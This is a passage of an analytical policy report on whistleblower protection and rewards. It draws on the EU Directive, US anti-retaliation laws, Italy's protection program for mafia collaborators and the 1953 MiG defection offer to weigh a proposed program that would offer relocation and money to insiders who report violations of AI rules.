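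Offering relocation to AI insiders would start a new program rather than change an existing one, so the evidence on whole programs is more relevant than the court rulings. But the American programs began with two advantages that a new international body would not have: experienced lawyers who would take a case without payment in advance, and courts that could force a firm to hand over its records. If Nguyen and Perez are right that reporters mainly lack the means to pursue a case, a body that offered safety and money without such legal support would persuade fewer insiders to report than the size of its offer suggests.

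## Protection without rewards: the EU Directive and anti-retaliation laws

The American programs both pay and protect insiders, so their results cannot show what protection does alone. The EU Directive offers protection without payment. EU lawmakers adopted it because they believed that fear kept people silent. In a 2017 survey, 5 percent of Europeans had experienced or witnessed corruption, and 81 percent of those had not reported it. In the technical annex to its *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, the European Economic and Social Committee attributes this silence mainly to fear of retaliation.

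"Mainly" may be too strong. The anti-corruption group Transparency International EU reported from the same survey that nearly a third of respondents saw a lack of protection. That is a large share, but it leaves room for other reasons for not reporting. A ban on dismissal does little for someone who has no proof or expects the authorities to do nothing.

### Whether Europeans report more corruption now

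The EU has repeated its corruption survey since then. The table combines the 2017 figures with later ones from the European Commission, Euronews (2025) and Anti-Corruption Portal's *Eurobarometer 2026* (2026).

| Survey | Met corruption | Of those, reported it | Know where to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5% | 19% | – |
| 2019 | – | – | 44% |
| 2022 | – | 15% | – |
| 2025 | 5% | about 20% | – |
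| 2026 | 5% | 21% | 45% |

Most member states passed their laws in 2023, so the first three surveys came before most of the new protection. Among people who encountered corruption, the share who reported it has risen by six percentage points since 2022 but by only two since 2017. If 26,000 people answer such a survey, about 1,300 of them have encountered corruption, and chance alone can easily move the share who reported it by two points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the six-point rise, but that rise is measured from 2022, the year with the lowest share.

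The survey is also a poor test of the Directive. It includes people who encountered corruption as patients or customers, whereas the Directive protects those who learn of a breach through work. The Directive does not explicitly require national laws to cover corruption. NEIWA (2026), a network of the national authorities that handle whistleblowing, says some organizations have ignored reports of possible corruption for this reason. Reports of food or transport safety breaches could have risen without affecting these figures.

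Two other results suggest that many people do not know about the new laws. The share who know where to report corruption has barely changed in seven years. According to eucrim's *Eurobarometer*, the 2024 survey found that a growing number of citizens believed whistleblowers lacked protection, although nearly every country had a new law by then. The inequality from the economic models uses the insider's own estimate of the risk, and a law does not change that estimate if the insider has not heard of it.

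### What national counts show

Denmark has one of the clearer national records. Its whistleblower law took effect in December 2021, and Transparency International Denmark's *Whistleblowing in Denmark 2025* (2026) draws on the annual reports public bodies must publish. Cases have risen every year since 2022, most sharply between 2022 and 2023. These bodies reject about 60 percent of cases each year, usually because the subject or the reporter falls outside the law.

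The rejected share of Danish reports stayed about the same as cases rose, so the additional reports were about as likely to qualify as the earlier ones. In the Hamburg experiment, by contrast, protecting every reporter lowered the share of true reports. But qualifying under the law is different from being true, because a public body can accept a mistaken report or reject an accurate complaint about the reporter's own working conditions, which Danish law generally does not cover.

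Transparency International Denmark thinks more people know about the reporting schemes and that trust in them has slowly grown. Publicity probably explains part of the increase. The Danish Data Protection Agency runs a national scheme for people who want to report outside their organization. In 2023 it renamed the scheme, explained more clearly what people could report, and advertised in three trade journals. Reports rose significantly in 2024, and the agency credits greater public awareness. The legal protection had been in place since 2021, so it cannot easily explain a jump three years later.

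Counts from different countries are hard to compare because the laws define a report differently. The EESC describes the rules in five member states.

| Country | Current law | Protection before it | What a report may concern | Main outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | December 2021 | No general law | EU breaches, other serious offenses and serious matters such as sexual harassment | Data Protection Agency |
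| France | March 2022 | General law from 2016 | Crimes, breaches of law, threats to the public interest | Defender of Rights |
| Italy | March 2023 | Separate rules for public and private sectors | Breaches of EU or national law that harm the public interest | Anti-corruption authority |
| Latvia | February 2022 | General law from 2019 | Any violation that affects the public interest | State Chancellery as contact point |
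| Romania | December 2022 | Public sector only | Breaches of EU law and some breaches of national law | National Integrity Agency |

An increase in reports in Denmark after 2021 follows the country's first general whistleblower law, while an increase in France follows changes to a law that was already six years old. Latvia requires reporters to give their name and address, so its count leaves out people who will only report anonymously, whereas Danish internal channels have to accept anonymous reports. French law protects only people who report without direct payment, so an insider who was paid for the same information might not count as a whistleblower.

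Authorities may also count reports at different stages. Suppose two countries each receive 500 reports, of which the law covers 200. If one country publishes the number it received and the other publishes the number it accepted, the first appears to have two and a half times as many whistleblowers.

Article 27 of Directive (EU) 2019/1937 should provide better evidence. It requires member states to send the European Commission annual figures on the reports their authorities received, the investigations and proceedings that followed, and the outcomes, along with any estimates they have of the financial damage and the money recovered. But they must send these figures only "if they are available at a central level". The duty also covers only reports to outside authorities, although the Directive encourages workers to use their employer's channel first. The statistics therefore don't show the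 effect of the channels inside organizations, which are the Directive's largest practical change.

NEIWA says many states send partial data that are often not comparable and do not give a reliable picture of the Directive's effects. It wants every outside authority to collect and publish the same figures. Slovenia already goes beyond Article 27. Employers required to run a reporting channel and the outside authorities must send the country's anti-corruption authority, Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije, data on every report they received the previous year, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice on the authority's site.

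### A comparison with the United Kingdom

The only available comparison with a country outside the Directive comes from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and reporting software. NAVEX publishes the median number of reports per 100 employees across organizations. The numbers appear in Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Directive spurs surge in whistleblowing reports*.

| Median reports per 100 employees | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
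|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.53 | 0.63 | +0.10 |
| United Kingdom | 0.53 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Difference | | | +0.20 |

Treated as a difference-in-differences estimate, this means that the Directive added 0.20 reports per 100 employees a year, or 20 reports in an organization with 10,000 workers. But half of the estimate comes from the fall in Britain, which nobody has explained. If British reporting fell for reasons that did not affect the rest of Europe, the British figure is a poor guide to what would have happened without the Directive.

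The set of organizations may also have changed. The Directive forced many employers to set up a channel, and some of them probably became NAVEX customers. A firm with 60 workers has a rate of 1.67 per 100 if it receives one report and zero if it receives none, so a group of small new customers could move the median in either direction even if workers' willingness to report stayed the same. Two years of data also cannot show whether the two regions followed the same trend before 2022. Some of the new reports may be concerns that workers used to raise with a manager in person.

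NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing and Compliance in Europe* reports that organizations in mainland Europe still receive fewer reports than those in North America. NAVEX thinks this is largely because countries such as the United Kingdom, which has had a whistleblowing law since 1999, have had longer to get used to the practice. Its own figures for 2023 do not fit that explanation well, since the British reporting rate was about a third lower than the European one.

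Investigators fail to substantiate more than half of all reports, and the share is similar across regions. Europe's newer laws have therefore not produced a visible wave of weak reports inside companies. But employers usually decide whether a report is substantiated, and they may have reasons to find that it is not. European workers also report anonymously more often than workers elsewhere. NAVEX gives several possible reasons, including worry about retaliation. Workers who trusted the law to protect them would have less need to hide their names.

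### Strong bans and weak remedies

Several reviews in 2026 examined whether the national laws would help a reporter who suffered retaliation. The most systematic is *Raising the Floor* (2026), which the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, prepared for the Whistleblowing International Network. It grades all 27 national laws against 20 standards. The average score is 14.2, and every country scores between 10 and 18. The table shows how closely the laws as a group meet some of the standards.

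| What the law should do | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Protect former workers, contractors and others connected to the workplace | 94% |
| Ban a broad range of retaliation | 91% |
| Cancel contract terms that forbid reporting | 89% |
| Provide relief, such as continued pay, while a case is pending | 56% |
| Compensate a winning reporter in full | 50% |
| Make the employer prove that the harm had nothing to do with the report | 41% |
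| Guarantee a return to the same job or status | 35% |
| Protect what workers report as part of their normal duties | 15% |

The laws are strongest in defining who is protected and what employers may not do, and weakest on what happens when an employer does it anyway. The last row matters for people such as auditors and safety engineers, whose job is to tell a superior about problems. They would normally do so in a memo or meeting, but in most countries the law protects them only if they use the official channel.

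These weaknesses reduce *s*, the share of the loss that a program removes. In the earlier example, job protection removed half of the engineer's $800,000 loss, and a reward worth $300,000 was then enough to make her report. Suppose instead that she has a 40 percent chance of winning a retaliation case and that the court would restore half of what she lost. The law then removes only 20 percent of her loss. If the chance of retaliation is still 50 percent, her cost of reporting is $330,000, against a gain of $350,000 with the reward, so she would still report, but by a narrow margin. If retaliation would also leave her with $60,000 in legal fees that no court will refund, her cost rises to $360,000 and she stays silent.

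Nowers (2026), in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, summarizes interviews by the VoiceGuard project with 16 whistleblowers and 32 lawyers, judges, psychologists and other professionals in six countries. Courts often cap the legal costs a winner can recover below market rates, so a whistleblower can win and still lose money. Retaliation comes quickly, but a judgment takes years. Retaliation also often takes forms that employment law handles badly, such as isolation or blacklisting.

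In their review for Transparency International, *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?*, Rebegea and Terracol (2026) came to similar conclusions about remedies and the burden of proof. They also found that the responsible authorities are fragmented, lack resources and struggle to prevent retaliation. According to Nowers, the review found that penalties range from €15 to €1 million and that authorities rarely impose them. It also found that authorities process few reports that they formally recognize as whistleblowing.

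These reviews come largely from organizations that campaign for whistleblowers. The Government Accountability Project graded the text of the laws, and some of its standards go beyond the Directive, so a low score does not always mean a breach of EU law. VoiceGuard's interviews do not show how common bad experiences are, because people whose reports went smoothly have less reason to talk to researchers. In Luxembourg, 80 percent of those asked felt their report was handled professionally, and 60 percent felt protected, compared with 12.5 percent in the other five countries. The whole study included 16 whistleblowers, so the Luxembourg figures can represent only a handful.

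NEIWA, the network of national whistleblowing authorities, describes much the same problems, and it has less reason to exaggerate because the criticism falls partly on its own members. Employees often do not trust the internal channels that the Directive created. In some countries, a person who goes straight to the police or a prosecutor has no protection, even when reporting a serious crime. The Government Accountability Project adds that a badly designed channel can alert the people responsible for a violation, giving them time to hide the evidence and discredit the reporter. In five countries, and in Belgium's public sector, protection begins only once a person reports, so an employer can dismiss someone who is still collecting documents to prove the violation.

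State insiders have the weakest protection. Latvia does not treat disclosure of classified information as whistleblowing, and NEIWA reports that some states exclude soldiers or intelligence staff from protection altogether. Denmark is more generous and runs separate external channels for reports about its police and defense intelligence services.

The EESC consulted 84 organizations, most of them during visits to the five countries in the table above. Its members concluded in June 2026 that protection "must work in practice, not only on paper", in the words of the EESC announcement's title. The organizations disagreed about whether the Directive had helped. Some Danish groups thought it had strengthened protection, while others argued that strict confidentiality duties now discourage people from taking matters of public interest to the press.

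### Why nobody has isolated the Directive's effect

The Commission had until December 17, 2025, to assess how the Directive was working, but it consulted the public from January 28 to April 22, 2026, according to PwC Plus' *Whistleblower Protection Directive*. On November 27, 2026, Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije reported that national experts had met in Brussels to discuss a supporting study's preliminary findings and the statistics for 2024 and 2025. By then the evaluation was more than eleven months late.

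It could lead to a revision of the law. Nowers reports that civil society groups fear this would weaken it, because the EU is trying to reduce the administrative burden on companies. As of April 2026, the Commission had taken governments to court for missing the deadline, but Whistleblowing Monitor had recorded no enforcement action over the content of their laws.

No causal study of the Directive seems to exist yet. National laws took effect at different times between 2021 and 2024, with Estonia and Poland finishing last, so researchers could compare changes in the early countries with changes in the late ones, as Dey and colleagues did with American courts. The comparison could still mislead, because a government that resists scrutiny might both delay its whistleblower law and have officials who are becoming more corrupt.

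The bigger obstacle is measurement. Many countries have no consistent count of reports from before their law, and the law changed what counts as a report. Researchers would need an outcome that authorities record the same way before and after the law, such as the results of random safety inspections.

Researchers could also use the Directive's 50-worker threshold for internal channels to compare firms with 45 and 55 workers. Workers at both are protected against retaliation, so the comparison could show whether the channel affects reporting, but not whether the protection does.

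### American evidence on the cost of retaliation

The United States has also tried job protection without payment. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars listed companies from punishing employees who report fraud. A punished employee can seek reinstatement and back pay through the Labor Department. The SEC reward program began in 2010, so for eight years most employees who knew of fraud at listed companies were promised protection but could not expect a reward.

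Dyck and colleagues studied corporate frauds from the years around the act and found that employees exposed a smaller share of them after it than before. They argue that keeping one's job is worth little when colleagues turn hostile or when the fraud brings the company down. The evidence is suggestive at best, because employees exposed only about three dozen of the frauds in the study and a few cases could change the result. The share could also have fallen because auditors and regulators became better at finding fraud, which was another purpose of the act.

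The Labor Department's handling of complaints is a more direct reason for doubt. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, the legal scholar Richard Moberly (2007) examined the first three years of decisions under the act. Only 3.6 percent of employees won at the first stage, and 6.5 percent won on appeal. Some others probably settled. If the engineer expected a 4 percent chance of recovering her whole loss, the act would lower her cost of reporting only from $410,000 to $394,000.

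Unemployment benefits offer a cleaner test, because they reduce the loss from dismissal without requiring workers to prove why they were dismissed. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with regulators after American states raised these benefits. Lawmakers rarely raise benefits because of safety violations at particular workplaces, so the increases are a reasonable way to isolate the effect of a smaller loss.

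If a state raises its maximum unemployment benefit from $400 to $450 a week and pays it for 26 weeks, a dismissed worker gets at most $1,300 more. That could decide whether factory workers who live from one paycheck to the next can risk complaining, but it would make almost no difference to the engineer who stands to lose $800,000. Safety complaints also differ from reports of fraud, because the person who complains about an unguarded machine may be the one who has to use it.

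The American results suggest that insiders respond more to help they can count on than to a larger sum that depends on winning a lawsuit. Reports from NEIWA, the network of European whistleblowing authorities, fit this pattern. NEIWA says that a few member states offer whistleblowers legal, financial or psychological help, and that feedback has been overwhelmingly positive. Some governments fund the financial support from fines. NEIWA now wants the Directive to require income support for whistleblowers who lose their pay. These payments would arrive while cases were pending, a period for which the Government Accountability Project found many national laws weak.

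## Protection with relocation: Italy's 1991 law on mafia collaborators

Italy created its program for collaborators of justice to protect insiders whose associates kill informers. Higher unemployment benefits may help an insider who fears losing a job, but they don't address this danger. The program also covers collaborators' families.

### How inside witnesses changed mafia trials

For decades Italian prosecutors had hardly any inside witnesses against the mafia, and most of their big trials failed. In 1968 a court acquitted every defendant in a case about the heroin trade. Another trial from that period convicted only ten of 114 defendants. In 1969 a court tried 64 men from Corleone, in Sicily, over a feud that had killed more than fifty people. According to *Accomplice-Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2009), the judge and jury acquitted all 64 after receiving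 an anonymous letter threatening to butcher them and their families if they convicted anyone.

Tommaso Buscetta, a member of Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian mafia, was the first important insider to talk. In the 1980s he told the judge Giovanni Falcone that a single commission ran the organization, which allowed prosecutors to hold its leaders responsible for crimes others carried out. Using evidence from Buscetta and another member, Salvatore Contorno, a court in Palermo convicted 360 of 474 defendants in 1987. Italy had no protection program yet, so Buscetta lived in the United States under a new identity.

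Few others followed him until 1991, when Italy introduced protection by a decree in January and leniency by another in May. Under the January decree, a prosecutor proposes someone whose statements have put them in serious danger, a commission decides, and a special police service finds them a home, pays the rent and a monthly allowance, and issues cover documents. The May decree also lengthened sentences for mafia members, which gave them a further reason to talk in addition to leniency and protection. Because the two decrees came so close together, we cannot tell from the later rise in cooperation how many members came forward in order to be relocated.

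### The model of a boss and a soldier

Acconcia and colleagues model a boss who plans a crime and pays a soldier, a low-ranking member, to commit it. If investigators open a case, the soldier can stay silent and risk conviction, or testify against the boss in return for a lighter sentence. Some officials are corrupt and will acquit both men if the soldier stays silent, but they cannot save the boss once he testifies. In simplified notation, the soldier testifies if

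*T* > (1 − *a* − *c*) × *Y* + *R*.

*Y* is the sentence for the crime, *a* is the share of it that the state forgives, and *c* is the chance of conviction if the soldier stays silent. *R* is the loss he expects from the mafia's revenge, and *T* is the burden on him of facing trial, including fear for his children or lost trust in his clan. *Y*, *R* and *T* are measured in years of prison or their equivalent. Leniency raises *a*, and relocation lowers *R*.

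Suppose a soldier faces 20 years, has a 50 percent chance of conviction if he stays silent, and counts the mafia's revenge as equal to 6 years in prison. Leniency would take 60 percent off his sentence, and relocation would reduce the expected loss from revenge to 1 year.

| Offer | Cost of testifying (years) | Cost of silence (years) | Testifies if *T* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26 | 10 + *T* | 16 |
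| Relocation only | 21 | 10 + *T* | 11 |
| Leniency only | 14 | 10 + *T* | 4 |
| Both | 9 | 10 + *T* | Any value |

Leniency helps the soldier more than relocation here because it saves him 12 years, while relocation saves him the equivalent of 5. If he had counted revenge as equal to 20 years, relocation would have saved him the equivalent of 19 and helped him more than leniency.

Longer sentences can make a soldier less willing to testify. If the state forgives 40 percent of a sentence and the chance of conviction is 50 percent, a soldier who testifies serves 60 percent for certain, while one who stays silent serves 50 percent on average. Raising the sentence from 10 to 20 years widens that gap from one year to two.

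Leniency also has a drawback, because soldiers who expect it will join a crime for less pay. Suppose every crime leads to an investigation, and an amnesty persuades half of the soldiers to testify. If each of them ends up €100,000 better off than if he had stayed silent, the average soldier gains €50,000, and the boss can pay him that much less. But the boss's own chance of conviction rises from, say, 20 to 80 percent whenever a soldier testifies, or by 30 percentage points on average. If going to prison would be as bad for the boss as losing €2 million, the added risk is equivalent to a loss of €600,000, far more than he saves on pay.

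In the model, some leniency is always better than none. But beyond a certain point, a more generous amnesty attracts few new witnesses and mainly rewards soldiers who would have testified anyway, which lets the boss pay his soldiers less. The best amnesty is more generous when the mafia's revenge is harsher, the courts are weaker and the soldier's evidence is better. Against a close-knit or very violent group, the best policy can even be a full amnesty plus money for the witness.

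In an extended version of the model, two soldiers each worry that the other will testify, so the state can offer each of them a little less, unless it needs both testimonies to convict the boss.

Acconcia and colleagues assume in their model that soldiers never come forward before an investigation and that bosses never testify, because both were rare in Italy. The model therefore cannot predict whether a better offer would persuade people whom nobody suspects to come forward, and those are the people a verification body would most want to hear from.

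### Four tests of the Italian program

Acconcia and colleagues tested the model's predictions with data on crimes, prosecutions, arrests and trials.

| Outcome | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia murders | Up to 2007 | Other murders, robberies and kidnappings | 719 in 1991, 119 in 2007 |
| Prosecutions per crime reported by police | 1993–2005 | Ordinary criminal gangs, whose members could not get the same leniency | Up 0.116 a year for mafia cases and 0.029 for gangs, in the four main mafia regions |
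| Arrests of fugitive bosses | 1995–2005 | The three largest mafias with one another | More arrests where more members cooperated |
| New collaborators | 2000–2007 | Court districts and years with different acquittal rates | About 0.9 fewer a year per district when the share of acquittals was 10 points higher, in the ten main mafia districts |

Murder counts avoid the counting problem that makes tips hard to interpret, because the police learn of nearly every murder. Mafia murders had been rising for years and fell after 1991. The same reversal happened in Naples, Reggio Calabria, Catania and Caserta, where different mafias operate, so the end of a single feud is an unlikely explanation. A general fall in crime is also unlikely, because kidnappings and robberies of banks and post offices rose during the 1990s, and murders did not decline in regions with little organized crime.

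Even so, other murders in Italy also fell. There were about half as many mafia murders as other intentional murders in 1991 and about a fifth as many in 2007, which implies that other murders fell from about 1,400 to about 600. If mafia murders had fallen in the same proportion, there would have been nearly 300 in 2007, so less than half of their drop from 719 to 119 went beyond the general decline. That part is still large, but murders are an imperfect measure of mafia business. A clan that has beaten its rivals, or wants to avoid police attention, may kill fewer people and earn more.

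The prosecution test compares two similar crimes, membership of a mafia and membership of an ordinary criminal gang. Over the 12 years, prosecutions per reported crime rose by about 1.4 for mafia cases in the main mafia regions and by about 0.35 for gang cases. This ratio can exceed one because collaborators talk directly to prosecutors, who can then open cases that the police never reported. The ratio would also rise if the police reported fewer crimes.

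Acconcia and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run a robust before-and-after test of prosecution rates. Their provincial figures start in 1993, and for 1988 to 1992 they had only national totals. The upward trend may have started before the law. They add that the state may have moved resources to mafia cases at about the same time, that a more aggressive generation of prosecutors may have pushed for the law, or that parliament may have acted just when many disgruntled mafia members were ready to defect.

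The arrest figures suggest that collaborators helped the police reach the top of the organizations, as the model predicts. But the comparison covers only three groups, which would rank in the same order on both measures one time in six by chance. The arrests may also have come first, if members decided to collaborate after their clan lost its boss.

The test of the courts is the most careful of the four, because it compares changes within the same district and controls for nationwide changes from year to year. Fewer members cooperated where courts acquitted more defendants, perhaps because a soldier who expects an acquittal has little reason to testify. Across all 17 districts in the sample, however, the effect was smaller, and Acconcia and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero.

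Good witnesses also lead to fewer acquittals, so cause could run the other way. To address this, the researchers used past corruption convictions to predict acquittals, and the estimated effect grew to about 2.6 fewer collaborators for every 10-point rise in acquittals. This assumes that corruption convictions lead to better courts. The researchers concede that the result would be puzzling if many convictions were instead a sign of widespread corruption.

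### Relocation and the crackdown of 1992

None of the four tests isolates relocation. A mafia member who received a new home could also hope for a shorter sentence, and the state soon made conditions much worse for members who stayed silent. Mafia bombs killed Falcone in May 1992 and his colleague Paolo Borsellino in July. A June decree allowed the government to cut mafia prisoners off from the outside world and allowed collaborators to testify by video. After Borsellino's death, the government sent soldiers to Sicily and moved bosses to island prisons.

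These measures would have encouraged cooperation even without relocation. In the model's terms, harsher prisons raise *Y*, and a larger police effort raises *c*. Nationally, prosecutions for mafia membership jumped in 1992 relative to the crimes that police reported, which fits the crackdown at least as well as the 1991 decrees. The murders may also have discouraged cooperation, because informers had less reason to trust the protection of a state that had failed to protect its best-known judges.

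Some insiders also had personal reasons to talk. Falcone thought members were more willing to talk when trust inside the organization had broken down, and those on the losing side of Sicily's mafia war of the early 1980s could take revenge by testifying. Francesco Mannoia, who cooperated after Buscetta, was the first collaborator from the winning side.

Relocation was probably necessary for many collaborators, since few people would testify against Cosa Nostra if they had to return home afterward. We don't know whether relocation alone would have been enough, because Italy has never offered it to mafia members without leniency for long enough to compare.

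### Who stayed silent

The program mostly reached members already under investigation, and several of the most powerful bosses refused to cooperate even when facing multiple life sentences. Acconcia and colleagues name Totò Riina, Bernardo Provenzano, Luciano Liggio, Raffaele Cutolo and Francesco Schiavone, who claimed to be protecting their status as "men of honor". Schiavone, a boss of the Camorra, the mafia of the Naples area, began talking to prosecutors in 2024, after about 26 years in prison, but his collaboration failed within months.

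The best-known gap is in Calabria, home of the 'Ndrangheta, which recruits largely among blood relatives. Acconcia and colleagues write that only 95 of its former members were in the program at the end of 2008, but their table gives 101 and lists 95 for the Sacra Corona Unita, a mafia from Puglia. Either figure is small next to the 294 collaborators who had given evidence about the Camorra. Acconcia and colleagues attribute the difference to family ties, since a member who testifies may send a father or brother to prison. Relocating an entire extended family is also difficult.

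Other figures in the same study weaken this explanation. Between 1995 and 2005, the program had about 27 'Ndrangheta collaborators for every 100 people prosecuted as members of that mafia, compared with 25 for the Sicilian mafia and 20 for the Camorra. Calabria may therefore have had few collaborators partly because prosecutors brought fewer cases there. Family ties could still have kept many members silent, since the figures leave out members who were never prosecuted.

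### The 2001 reform and the numbers since

Parliament tightened the rules in 2001. Collaborators have six months to reveal everything they know, and can enter the full program only after the authorities have assessed their reliability. They have to hand over their assets, and they must normally serve at least a quarter of their sentence, or ten years of a life sentence, before they can receive prison benefits. According to the Interior Ministry's latest report to parliament on the program, *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2025), the reform also reserved relocation and new identities for people in the greatest danger, while others receive lesser protection.

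The table compares the number of collaborators in the program at the end of 2008 and the end of 2024, grouped by the mafia they belonged to or gave evidence about.

| | 2008 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camorra | 294 | 217 | −26% |
| Sicilian mafia | 239 | 143 | −40% |
| 'Ndrangheta | 101 | 126 | +25% |
| Puglian mafias and others | 199 | 221 | +11% |
| Total | 833 | 707 | −15% |

The growth in the number of 'Ndrangheta collaborators suggests that some members will collaborate despite family ties, though prosecutors focusing more on Calabria may also have contributed to it.

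The overall decline does not show that the 2001 reform discouraged people from collaborating. Both counts come from after the reform, and the size of the program depends on how long people stay as well as on how many join. If 70 collaborators enter each year and stay for ten years, the program has 700 members. If the authorities shorten the average stay to seven years, the program shrinks to 490, even though just as many people come forward.

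In 2024 the commission provisionally admitted 71 collaborators and ended protection for 207. It expelled 48 of them for breaking their commitments, and most of the rest left because the commission no longer saw grounds for protecting them. Acconcia and colleagues also found no statistically significant break in the trend of mafia prosecutions after the reform. That is weak evidence that the reform did little harm, since prosecutions depend on much more than new collaborators.

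Collaborators remain useful to the courts for years. In 2024 the program had roughly 730 collaborators on average. They made about 1,900 trips to court under escort and gave evidence by video about 2,750 times, which averages more than six appearances each.

### Innocent witnesses

Until 2001, Italian law gave the same protection to collaborators and to people who testified against a mafia but had never belonged to one. It now treats these witnesses separately and more generously. When they leave the program, they can receive a lump sum worth up to ten years of their monthly allowance, compared with five years for collaborators. The state can also buy the homes they had to leave, compensate them for lost earnings, and give them public sector jobs.

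At the end of 2024 the program had 54 innocent witnesses, or one for every 13 collaborators. The Ministero dell'interno lists 2024 spending that works out at about €99,000 per witness and €72,000 per collaborator, including support for their families. These figures cover allowances, rent, lump sums and similar expenses, and do not appear to include police salaries.

The simplest explanation for the difference in numbers is that innocent witnesses have no sentence to reduce. In the model, *Y* is zero for them, so testifying only exposes them to revenge. A good relocation offer can reduce that risk, but they still need another reason to testify.

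However, the comparison cannot measure the effect of leniency, because the two groups know different things. Many innocent witnesses are victims, such as business owners who refused to pay protection money. Few of them can describe the inside of a clan, and most people who can are members. A company that breaks an AI rule would have a much larger pool of innocent witnesses than a mafia does, because hundreds of its employees may know about the violation and have committed no crime.

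Innocent witnesses also show how reluctant people are to move. The law lets them, unlike collaborators, stay at home under guard, and 23 of them, about 43 percent, were doing so at the end of 2024. Many of them run businesses that they would lose by leaving. But the ministry says some witnesses with businesses in mafia-controlled areas have precarious finances, often because of local hostility.

According to L'Indipendente's *Abbandonati dallo Stato dopo aver denunciato la mafia* (2026), a group of witnesses says the state has abandoned them. Their complaints include missing pension contributions and unkept promises from parliament. Witnesses who left the program years ago frequently send the ministry requests, mostly for money. The ministry considers most of their problems unrelated to protection, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it would otherwise owe them more. Potential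 witnesses are likely to hear of such disputes, which could make them doubt the state's other promises.

### False accusations

Rewarding people for naming others gives them a reason to lie, especially if they have long prison sentences. In 1983, before the program existed, informers from the Camorra accused Enzo Tortora, a popular television presenter, of dealing drugs. A court sentenced him to ten years in 1985, and an appeal court cleared him the next year.

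A worse case concerned the murder of Borsellino. Vincenzo Scarantino, a minor criminal from Palermo, falsely confessed to helping steal the car that carried the bomb, and several men received life sentences partly on his word. In 2008 Gaspare Spatuzza, a mafia killer who had become a collaborator, revealed that he had stolen the car himself. Courts later overturned the convictions, and one concluded that investigators had induced Scarantino to lie. Relocation played little part in his false confession, because officials were under pressure to solve a notorious murder and had a vulnerable man willing to say what they wanted.

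Courts require other evidence to support a collaborator's testimony, which makes invented accusations harder to sustain. The six-month limit also helps, because collaborators cannot add new names later to extend their benefits. But investigators could miss some true information if a frightened witness takes longer to talk. Provisional protection starts before the authorities have finished checking the testimony, so an honest member does not have to wait for protection until the case is proven. The stricter rule in the Hamburg experiment left employees unprotected until their case was proven.

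Nobody seems to have counted how often collaborators accuse innocent people. Acquittals are a poor measure of this, because a true accusation can end in acquittal for lack of other evidence.

### Life under protection

At the end of 2024, the program included 761 collaborators and witnesses and 2,329 of their relatives, about three each, and 922 of the relatives were children. An offer of protection therefore usually covers a whole household, and an insider may turn it down because a spouse or teenager refuses to move.

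The ministry's psychologists found that the first months after leaving home are the hardest. Adults commonly have anxiety, depression and trouble adjusting, and children suffer from being uprooted. Some children speak only their local dialect and struggle to fit in elsewhere in Italy. According to the ministry, many children later do well at school and in sports. Welforum.it's *I minori nel programma di protezione* (2025) describes a study by Italy's children's ombudsman, whose expert commission looked for gaps in the legal protection of these children.

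In 2024 only 14 collaborators and about 40 relatives in the program found work, although some collaborators were in prison or under house arrest. Most people who leave the program rely on the lump sum, and collaborators with unpaid taxes, fines or court costs may lose it to the tax authorities. Current and former participants brought 87 legal challenges against the commission's decisions in 2024, and about three-quarters of rulings favored the commission.

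The small number of public complaints, which the ministry treats as a sign that the system works, is weak evidence because protected people depend on the state for their safety and income. They also need approval from prosecutors before giving interviews, and can lose their protection for breaking the interview rules.

Changes of identity are much rarer than relocation, and the commission approved only 17 in 2024. Most people in the program use cover documents, which match no entry in the population register and are valid only while the holder is in the program. The ministry wants to make permanent changes easier to obtain, partly because public databases are now linked. The commission has also decided to stop revoking new identities as a punishment, because returning to an old name could endanger a whole family for one person's mistake.

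The American witness security program, which Congress authorized in 1970, relies more than Italy's does on separating witnesses from their former lives. The U.S. Marshals Service moves witnesses and their families to another part of the country, normally under new names, and expects them to become self-supporting. As in Italy, most of the witnesses are criminals who testify against their associates, often in exchange for lighter sentences, so the effect of relocation cannot be separated from the effect of leniency here either.

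The Marshals Service has long said that nobody who followed its rules has been killed. This is impressive if true, but it leaves out people who broke the rules, for example by phoning a relative or visiting home. Homesick people make these mistakes, and how many do so depends partly on how bearable their new life is.

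## Offers of money and refuge to insiders of hostile states

The Italian and American witness programs protect people inside the country that runs the program. A state insider who reports to a foreign body must first escape a government that controls the borders, the police and the insider's relatives. Nobody has run a controlled study of offers to such people, and governments keep most of the results secret. In a few cases, though, the offer is public, and we can check who could have heard of it, who came, and whether they came because of it.

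### A reward the pilot had not heard of

In April 1953, near the end of the Korean War, the United States wanted to examine a MiG-15, the Soviet-built jet that North Korea and its allies were flying. General Mark Clark, who commanded the United Nations forces, offered $50,000 to any pilot who delivered a modern combat jet to South Korea, and another $50,000 to the first one. The offer, called Operation Moolah, also promised refuge and secrecy. American planes dropped more than a million leaflets along the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China, and 14 radio stations broadcast the offer.

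No pilot came before the armistice in July. On September 21, a North Korean lieutenant named No Kum-sok landed a MiG-15 near Seoul, and he eventually received $100,000. But *The MiG-15 and the Kadena Connection*, a US Air Force account from Kadena Air Base, reports that he learned of the offer only after he arrived. According to Friedman's *Operation Moolah*, No said that his squadron was 50 miles north of the river, where no leaflets fell, and had no radio. *The US Failed to Capture a MiG-15* (2026) also reports that the North Korean pilots were in Manchuria, where the leaflets did not reach them.

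These accounts probably all come from No himself, and a defector has reason to deny that he came for money. Still, his actions fit his story. He ignored the route on the leaflet, waited until the fighting was over, and had planned to leave since he entered the naval academy at 17. A soldier who helped print the leaflets told Friedman that some of them had turned up 200 miles inside China, so other pilots may have seen the offer, though none took it.

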